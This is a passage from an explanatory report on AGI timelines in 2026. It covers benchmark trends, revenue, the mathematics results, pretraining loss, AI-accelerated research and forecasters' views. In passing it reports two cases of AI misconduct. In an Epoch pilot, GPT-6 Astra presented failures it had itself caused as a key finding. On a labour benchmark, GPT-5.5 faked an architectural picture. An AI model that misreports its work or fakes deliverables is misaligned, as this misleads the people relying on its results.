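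The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant well beyond the range METR has measured and that an 80% success rate is good enough. It also covers only well-specified tasks in three technical fields. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), AI does worse on messier work, and the tasks it manages inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than such extrapolations imply.

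METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Work with a horizon a hundred times shorter than software's but the same doubling time would lag by 6.6 doublings. AI would then reach month-long tasks of that kind in late 2030 on the fast trend from September, and in early 2034 on the slow one. On these assumptions, AI could quite plausibly do month-long software projects before 2030. AGI in Todd's sense would arrive by then only if the fast trend held and the other fields were less than a hundredfold behind, or if progress sped up again.

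### Extrapolating revenue

Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark, because customers have to keep paying. By July 2026, revenue at the leading AI companies had reached about $100 billion a year. It grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. 80,000 Hours extrapolates this growth to $10 trillion a year, a hundredfold increase, because it reasons that AI systems generating that much revenue could probably do most remote work. The threshold is only an order-of-magnitude guess. It is just under a tenth of the world economy, while white-collar workers earn about a quarter.

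If revenue multiplies by g each year, it takes ln 100 / ln g years to grow a hundredfold, from $100 billion to $10 trillion. That is 4.2 years if revenue triples each year and 2.7 years if it grows 5.5-fold. Counting from the end of September 2026, revenue would reach $10 trillion around the end of 2030 at the slower rate, or in mid-2029 at the faster one.

These dates are similar to those from time horizons, but the evidence for them is weaker. In the last year of the faster path, customers would have to increase their spending by about $8 trillion, which they would do only if AI could already replace a large part of the workforce. But that ability is what the extrapolation is supposed to predict. Revenue growth so far shows that AI's usefulness has kept pace with a rapidly growing market, not that the abilities needed for the next hundredfold increase will arrive on schedule.

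### The mathematics results of 2026

In mathematics, AI went from hard exercises to open research problems within two years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the FrontierMath benchmark from very difficult problems with known answers. The best model in the first tests solved 2% of them. OpenAI's o3 reached 25% in December 2024, and by September 2026 the top score was 94%. That month GPT-6 Astra also saturated the benchmark's hardest tier, little more than a year after that tier was released.

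Also in September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd says formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, some of them decades old. Hardly any forecaster had expected this so soon. Todd had assumed a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights.

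These proofs were not in any model's training data, so they are strong evidence against the view that AI only repeats what people have written. They also show how much models can achieve when given a lot of time to think. OpenAI said its models produced more than 100 billion tokens in reaching the Navier–Stokes solution. At 300 tokens a minute, the rate 80,000 Hours uses for human thought, a person would need about 5.6 million hours, or nearly 2,800 work-years, to think through that many.

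But mathematics also suits current methods unusually well. A computer can often check whether an answer is right, which makes reinforcement learning effective, and a model can try many approaches using only computing time. The results are therefore good evidence about other fields where people can work at a screen and check the answer. 80,000 Hours expects AI to solve more open problems in such fields within a year or two, including theoretical physics, computer science, and chemical and biological modelling. The results are weaker evidence about work such as managing a hospital, where nobody can test a thousand plans and keep the best one.

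### The acceleration in pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a previously secret record of its pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI progress depends above all on how well models predict text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures this before any reinforcement learning. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over text the model has not seen, and a lower average means better prediction.

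OpenAI used code from its own codebase as the test text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is customary, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 40%, and the later model 47%. This seemingly small difference applies to every token the model reads or writes.

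METR analysed the data two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitting two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months at the new rate, compared with roughly three years at the old one. Pachocki added that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

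The record shows that pretraining has not stopped working, as Raschka (2026) pointed out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. It is less clear that the new rate will last. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reinforcement learning and reasoning. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, on a much larger supply of chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, most of the acceleration is a catch-up that OpenAI cannot repeat.

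Other evidence suggests caution. OpenAI's test text is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Broader capability indices show no similar break. METR tentatively attributes the gap between OpenAI's perplexity results and the capability measures to differences in how well models turn extra output into better results (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

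Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) stressed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when publishing Anthropic's own curve. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this omission for models that anyone can download. Capability rose about half as fast among models with equal pretraining loss as it did at the open frontier. The safest conclusion is that a driver that had contributed little at OpenAI for three years is contributing again, alongside the others. This makes a slowdown before 2028 less likely, even if the sevenfold figure exaggerates the change in overall progress.

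### AI that speeds up AI research

AI is strongest at coding and mathematics, which make up much of AI research. Many people therefore expect recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to start such a loop.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the first doubling of its algorithms' efficiency takes 12 months, and that each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the doubled workforce finishes the second in nine months, and the third takes less than seven. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows.

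In practice, researchers also need chips for experiments, and some algorithms greatly improve efficiency only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If past progress came partly from such methods, AI with a fixed supply of chips would achieve less than that progress suggests. Davidson concludes that the effect is real but probably small, because companies are likely to measure algorithmic progress every few months, and their training runs do not grow much in that time.

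There is good evidence that the first part of the loop exists. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the estimated coding speed-up rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. Staff also merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa calculates from this that coding agents alone plausibly make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic based on internal data. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

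That is still far from a self-sustaining loop. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that AI makes coders at AI companies about twice as productive today and, on current trends, would make them 20 times as productive in 2028, which it expects to be enough to speed up AI progress noticeably. Todd thinks the result could be three to five years of progress in less than one. But if coding takes up half of a researcher's time, doing it 20 times faster makes the researcher only 1.9 times as productive: 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 20). A larger gain requires researchers to shift their effort towards the work AI speeds up, or AI to take over the other half, which includes deciding what to try.

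AI does not yet seem able to automate AI research. METR (2026) found Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor at checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In February 2026, before most of the year's advances, Kwa's simple model projected 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. The feedback argument is therefore a reason to give early dates more weight than plain extrapolation does, but it is not enough to estimate a date.

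### Why growth has to slow around 2030

The trends so far have depended on inputs that grow much faster than the rest of the economy. The compute available for AI has roughly tripled every year. 80,000 Hours argues that companies can keep this up until about 2028 and will then run into several limits:

- Chips for AI already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones. After one more doubling of that share, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. These need machines that only one company, ASML, produces, and from 2029 ASML might be able to support growth of only 20% a year.
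- AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 at current levels of sales. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would take the figure to 40%.
- A training run 100 times larger than those planned for 2028 would require trillions of dollars of investment.
- Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress requires ever more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, and the industry cannot go on growing like that for long before it runs out of talented people.

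If chip production grows by 20% a year and chips become 30% more efficient, compute grows by about 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). A ninefold increase, which now takes two years, would take about five. 80,000 Hours estimates that, with fewer new researchers as well, two years' worth of progress could take five to seven years.

If AI's time horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2028, it will reach about 320 hours. At that pace, AI would reach year-long tasks in November 2029. If progress instead slows after 2028 as 80,000 Hours describes, each doubling would take 10 to 14 months, and AI would reach year-long tasks between early 2031 and early 2032.

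Todd concludes that either AI becomes good enough by around 2030 to pay for its own expansion and do its own research, or progress slows significantly. That would make AGI more likely in any one of the next few years than in any one year of the late 2030s. This reasoning is mostly sound, but the limits on growth are not fixed. With trillions of dollars in revenue, the industry could pay two or three times as much for electricity, and TSMC could invest far more than the $150 billion it has spent over the past five years. Progress would also continue during a slowdown, since compute growth of 50% a year is still very fast. If AI were close to AGI when the limits took hold, the delay might be only a few years.

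The argument also doesn't establish how close AI will be by then. Todd very roughly gives a 40% chance to AI with transformative effects within the next few years and 30% to a slower path that arrives before 2036. The remaining 30% includes decades of fairly normal life with much better tools. Todd adds that these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

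## What are the strongest objections to dates before 2030?

Serious arguments support the 30% chance Todd gives to decades of fairly normal life. Some imply that AI will still lack important abilities in 2030. Others accept that it may have them but expect the effects to take much longer. The results of 2026 refuted a few older objections, but the objections about learning on the job, research bottlenecks and slow adoption have held up better.

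### Most work has no answer key

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, but many jobs consist mostly of work that a computer can't check. These jobs also depend on things nobody has written down, such as which client hates phone calls. If training improves only what a computer can score, AI could outdo every mathematician and still be unable to do most jobs.

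Even in mathematics, some achievements take too long to evaluate to be used as rewards in a training run. In June 2026 Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how it can take a century to confirm the value of a conceptual breakthrough.

The best test of this objection so far is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which uses 240 real projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. They include animated advertisements, architectural drawings, data analysis and audio editing. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

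An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

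In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Agents delivered corrupt files, childlike drawings and, in one case, an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

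Better models explain only part of this rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until the work met its standards or the budget ran out. These changes are fair for measuring what AI can do, but they make the trend steeper than better models alone would.

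Fable 5.2 succeeds on 70 projects for every 100 it fails, while Manus succeeded on 2.6, so the odds of success grew 27-fold in just over a year. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the best agent would pass a 90% success rate around September 2027. This is a rough extrapolation from only two data points, though, and the remaining projects may be harder than the earlier ones.

The rise considerably weakens the verifiability objection, because AI has become much better at making animated advertisements even though no computer can reliably score them. But the index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, and every brief contains the information needed to do the job. The index is therefore a much better test of whether AI can do work whose quality is hard to define than of whether it can do work that depends on unwritten context.

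Epoch AI has tried to cover some of that gap by testing models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the criteria an employee would have to meet. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

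A person would still have to find and fix such mistakes, so meeting 65% of the criteria does not mean saving 65% of the labour. But the tasks are not permanently out of reach. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because AI now usually gets it right the first time and Epoch has partly automated it. The claim that AI improves more slowly at work without an automatic score still fits the evidence, but the claim that it cannot improve there at all is now hard to defend.

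### What benchmark scores leave out

Most benchmarks do not use human judges or real commissions, and critics have long distrusted them. One reason is that once someone publishes a set of questions, the answers can leak into training data, and a model may score well from memory. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new equivalents of a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new questions, but the best models' scores hardly changed. Mazeika and colleagues guard against leakage by keeping 230 of their 240 projects private. The open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 are stronger evidence against this objection, because there were no solutions to leak.

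Saturation is harder to avoid. Once AI could solve nearly all of FrontierMath, the benchmark was much less useful for distinguishing the best models, and researchers had to write harder questions. As Hong and colleagues point out, people often design new benchmarks to be difficult for current AI rather than to compare AI with humans. A long series of beaten benchmarks therefore shows rapid progress, but not how much further AI has to go before it can do a person's job.

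The most serious doubt is whether benchmark scores measure the ability to do real work. Mazeika and colleagues note that AI was already near human parity in 2025 on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks such as writing and web research. Yet the best agent could complete only one in 40 of the freelance projects they tested. Both results can be correct, because a project combines many tasks and a client may reject all of it for one bad part. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's general capability index, met Epoch's standard for employees.

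Automatic grading can widen the gap between AI models' scores and their ability to replace workers. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges. GPT-5.5 had also faked one architectural picture with an image generator, which a judge could catch only by opening the accompanying 3D model and seeing that it was malformed. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so automatic scores may be more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how close AI is to replacing a worker.

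The same data also cast doubt on METR's time horizon as a measure of progress towards AGI. The measure assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. But models were no less successful on freelance projects that had taken people longer. Agents finished some long digital art and coding projects in minutes but failed at shorter work such as transcribing music. An AI that completes month-long software projects might therefore still fail at an hour's work in another field, and a longer time horizon would not solve that problem.

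*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to choose test domains by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are uneven and many tasks do not justify the price of the best models. Its benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, biology and AI research. This is a sensible way to track where AI is most valuable, but most definitions of AGI require breadth, and a model could get the top score on such a benchmark while remaining weak at much ordinary work.

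### A missing ingredient

Many researchers think larger versions of today's models will never amount to AGI, because the models lack something people have, though these researchers disagree about what it is.

Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, meaning an internal model of how the physical world behaves. A person can picture what will happen if they push a glass towards the edge of a table, and can plan by imagining the results of different actions. LeCun thinks text contains too little information to teach this. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He left Meta to start a company that builds world models. He now expects AGI within several years, but through world models, and still regards language models as a dead end.

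LeCun also made a mathematical argument against language models. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, and no error can be undone, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in 10,000, an answer of a million tokens would be correct about four times in 10⁴⁴. The long proofs of 2026 refute this argument. Models make many mistakes while they work, but they can detect a mistake, go back and try something else, so errors do not simply accumulate.

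Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks handle situations similar to their training data but fail unpredictably in others. He recommends combining them with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. The title of his 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, now looks wrong, but his recommendation has held up better, partly because developers have followed it. AI agents now write and run programs, and some check their proofs with software that applies the rules of logic.

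François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that standard, a model that has practised a million puzzles may be skilled without being intelligent. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each follow an unfamiliar rule. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them. In December 2024 a version of o3 solved 76%, or 88% with much more computing power. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new problems but denied that it was AGI, and he later developed harder tests, including games that come without instructions. His criterion still stands, but the low early scores are no longer good evidence that language models will fail it.

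These doubts are widespread. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is weak evidence against AGI before 2030, because the question did not mention a date, and someone who expected a new method in 2027 could have given the same answer. The first reasoning models were also only a few months old at the time.

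Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, takes a similar view. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he thinks an age of scaling ended around 2025 and another age of research began in 2026. A month earlier, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, had said on the same podcast that AGI was still a decade away. He considered the remaining problems difficult but tractable. The date then depends on how soon researchers can find whatever is missing.

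### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Patel gave the clearest public account of one missing ability, continual learning. A new employee is often of little use in the first week but very useful after six months, because they have picked up the firm's habits and learned from their mistakes. A language model can keep notes, but its network normally stays the same while people use it. In June 2025, Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. The next month, on the Limitless Podcast, he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040.

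Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued against short timelines by pointing to how AI companies spent their money. They were paying an entire industry to build practice environments in which AI models learned to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. A system that learned like a person could pick up such skills on the job, which would make much of this training pointless. Patel took this spending as a sign that the companies were not close to building such a system. One reply is that they needed products to sell in the meantime and could not be sure when a better learner would arrive.

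Patel had reversed his position by November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason is the mathematics results. Toby Ord had objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find important new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company can use a training method that works even if nobody understands why. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers already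 knew of attention, its central mechanism, before the transformer was published in 2017, and Patel reports an Anthropic researcher's argument that they could have combined the pieces two years earlier. An AI that tirelessly tried such combinations could find many similar improvements.

He also points to Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and leading work does not mean doing it unaided. Still, the increase is consistent with METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic.

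Critics replied that AI research is harder to check than Patel supposes. Cindy Wu argued that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss and how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he commissioned, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, which AI researchers do and which could be automated along with the rest of their work.

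Wu's objection still has force. An automated researcher that only tried to lower pretraining loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A measure based on new video games would come closer to testing the ability Patel once considered the bottleneck, but a system could excel at games and still learn slowly in an office.

Patel has not concluded that current models have the missing ingredient. He still says that they are worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve a Millennium Prize problem cannot edit his videos. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, calls this combination of strengths and weaknesses "jagged AGI". Patel changed his mind because AI could find the ingredient itself, by making as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. His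 early date therefore depends on AI research speeding up that much once AI does the work.

### Bottlenecks that automation may not remove

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that a "software-only singularity" will happen soon. In this scenario, recursive self-improvement greatly speeds up AI progress while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Ten years of progress might then take six months. This is the main disagreement between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance within three years because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher estimate, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

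A simple model shows why well-informed people can disagree so much. Suppose research needs labour (L) and computing power for experiments (K), both equal to 1 today, and AI then increases L a millionfold while K stays the same.

| How labour and computing power combine | Speed of research | Speed after the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Labour can largely make up for scarce computing power | √(L × K) | 1,000 times today's |
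| Scarce computing power holds everything back | 2 / (1/L + 1/K) | Twice today's |

In the first case, a million AI researchers would make up for the shortage of chips by designing better experiments. In the second, most would be waiting for results. The real relationship could lie between these cases or beyond them, and nobody has observed research with a millionfold increase in labour.

METR found that progress on well-scoped tasks at Anthropic has doubled in pace, and Patel quotes its conclusion that most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI. A doubling caused by extra labour alone would already reach the ceiling in the second case, which counts against that extreme version of the bottleneck. But the supply of chips also grew, and a doubling is far less than ten years of progress in six months, so the finding does not settle the question.

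In an earlier discussion, described in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth. He doubted shorter timelines partly because he thought agency, the ability to pursue goals in a complicated world, might be much harder to build than specialised skill. If so, a model's skill at mathematics would be a poor guide to when it could run a business. Matthew Barnett, then his colleague at Epoch AI, expected substantial growth within 10 to 15 years.

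Erdil, one of the best-known sceptics of short timelines, now has a median of 2040 for full automation. His earlier forecast was for a somewhat different milestone, but he seems to have moved his expected date earlier by well over a decade in about two years. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. According to Patel's account of the debate, Erdil sees about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029.

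### Why the effects may come slowly

In 2025 Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also gave Patel a joint interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, in which one of them compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. Greater horsepower was only one part of that change, the speaker said, and farming, transport, law, finance and cities had to change too. However clever AI becomes, it may similarly need many other changes before it transforms the economy.

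Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed this into a general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish four stages: inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, deciding to use them, and reorganising work around them. They expect the full economic effects to take decades because each stage has its own speed limit.

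The limits are strictest where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a program that hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in its developer's tests, but an outside study found it missed two-thirds of cases. Such failures give hospitals, banks and regulators good reason to insist on long trials, even of a system that works.

In a follow-up in September 2025, they warned against treating a large number of users as proof of rapid adoption, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as a user. That summer, for example, Altman said that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users had been using reasoning models on a given day, almost a year after the first one appeared.

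In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted a limit to their argument in a joint statement with Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. Both sides agreed that an AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Such a system could help to redesign products, train staff and prepare evidence for regulators. Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to predictions of economic change from imperfect AI, but a much weaker one to predictions of when a company might first build AGI.

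Productivity statistics so far look normal. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is close to the average since 1947 and at the low end of the range for the past two years. Programmers are some of AI's heaviest users, but much of their gain does not reach customers, because writing code was only one of the things holding back useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, and downloads did not rise to match.

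Hong and colleagues suggest, however, that the effects could arrive suddenly. A firm saves little while it has to check and repair AI's work, but it can hand over the whole task once that work is reliably good enough. If many tasks reach that point at about the same time, productivity could jump after years of modest growth.

AI is still too small a part of the economy for the national figures to rule this out yet. The leading AI companies' worldwide revenue in July 2026 was equivalent to only about 0.3% of American GDP. If that revenue kept growing at its 2026 rate, it would reach about $3 trillion a year by mid-2028. If productivity growth were still ordinary with revenue at that level, it would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

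## What do independent forecasters expect, and how accurate have forecasts been?

People outside the AI companies disagree about when AGI will arrive even more than company leaders do. Large groups of researchers and forecasters have predicted demanding versions of it for around 2050, while the AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will match top experts at nearly everything before 2028. Nobody can check those forecasts yet, but many forecasters have also predicted benchmark results, revenue and mathematical discoveries, and progress on most of those questions was faster than they expected.

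### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey in 2023, with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. As a group, they gave high-level machine intelligence (machines that beat people at every task) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They gave full automation of labor a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. A year earlier, 738 researchers had put the 50% dates at 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. Sarma and colleagues consider the shift towards earlier dates robust, but not the dates themselves.

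A group's median forecast can stay the same while its members change their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2060, close to the 2058 estimate from a 2016 survey. But among people who answered both surveys, the combined estimate moved from 2062 to 2076. A median can also move because different people answered, so *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) tracks individuals. Several well-known forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, moved their dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier again in 2026.

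### Why wording moves the dates

Forecast dates depend on the definition, as the 69-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation shows, but they also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which an event had a 50% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. The second format tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which suggests that many respondents do not have a settled forecast.

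Survey results also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves. If three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 70%, 20% and 15%, the average is 35% and the median is 20%, and an analyst could defend either as the group's view.

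### Panels, platforms and Anthropic's staff

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, usually about world events. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them about a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
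- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the chance of agreement at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

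People usually quote 2050 without the condition. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 to remove the condition gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematics results, and its definition is harder to meet than most.

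The forecasts are also hard to interpret because panellists were predicting each other's opinions. In an earlier question, they estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of the scenario. It corrected this after criticism, according to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*. An expert could answer 23% because they were sure the state of AI in 2030 would be ambiguous, with 23% of the panel choosing "rapid", or because they saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would choose it.

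Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, defines AGI by listing concrete tests. Its stronger definition requires a system to, among other things, assemble a model car from instructions. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for the site's AGI milestones shrank from about 50 years to about five, counted from 2025, even for versions with a robotics test. Concrete tests make the questions easier to settle, but a system could pass them and still be unable to do most jobs.

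Anthropic compared its staff's expectations of AI with the public's in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differ mainly on how fast it will improve. Anthropic's staff have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join such a company. The question also didn't measure expectations of AGI, since a single Nobel-level discovery would not amount to it.

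### AI 2027 and its timeline model

The best-known detailed forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI automates coding and then research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, they still thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. They knew the detail made the whole story less likely to come true, but it also gave readers something to check.

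The dates drew on a model of when AI would become a superhuman coder. One version extended the trend in METR's time horizon to the length of task the forecasters thought such a coder would need to handle. Another estimated when AI would master a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for abilities the benchmark left out. The forecasters ran many simulations with different assumptions to produce a range of dates.

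The pseudonymous physicist titotal published the main technical criticism in June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Many of the simulations assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all later doublings fit into a finite period:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

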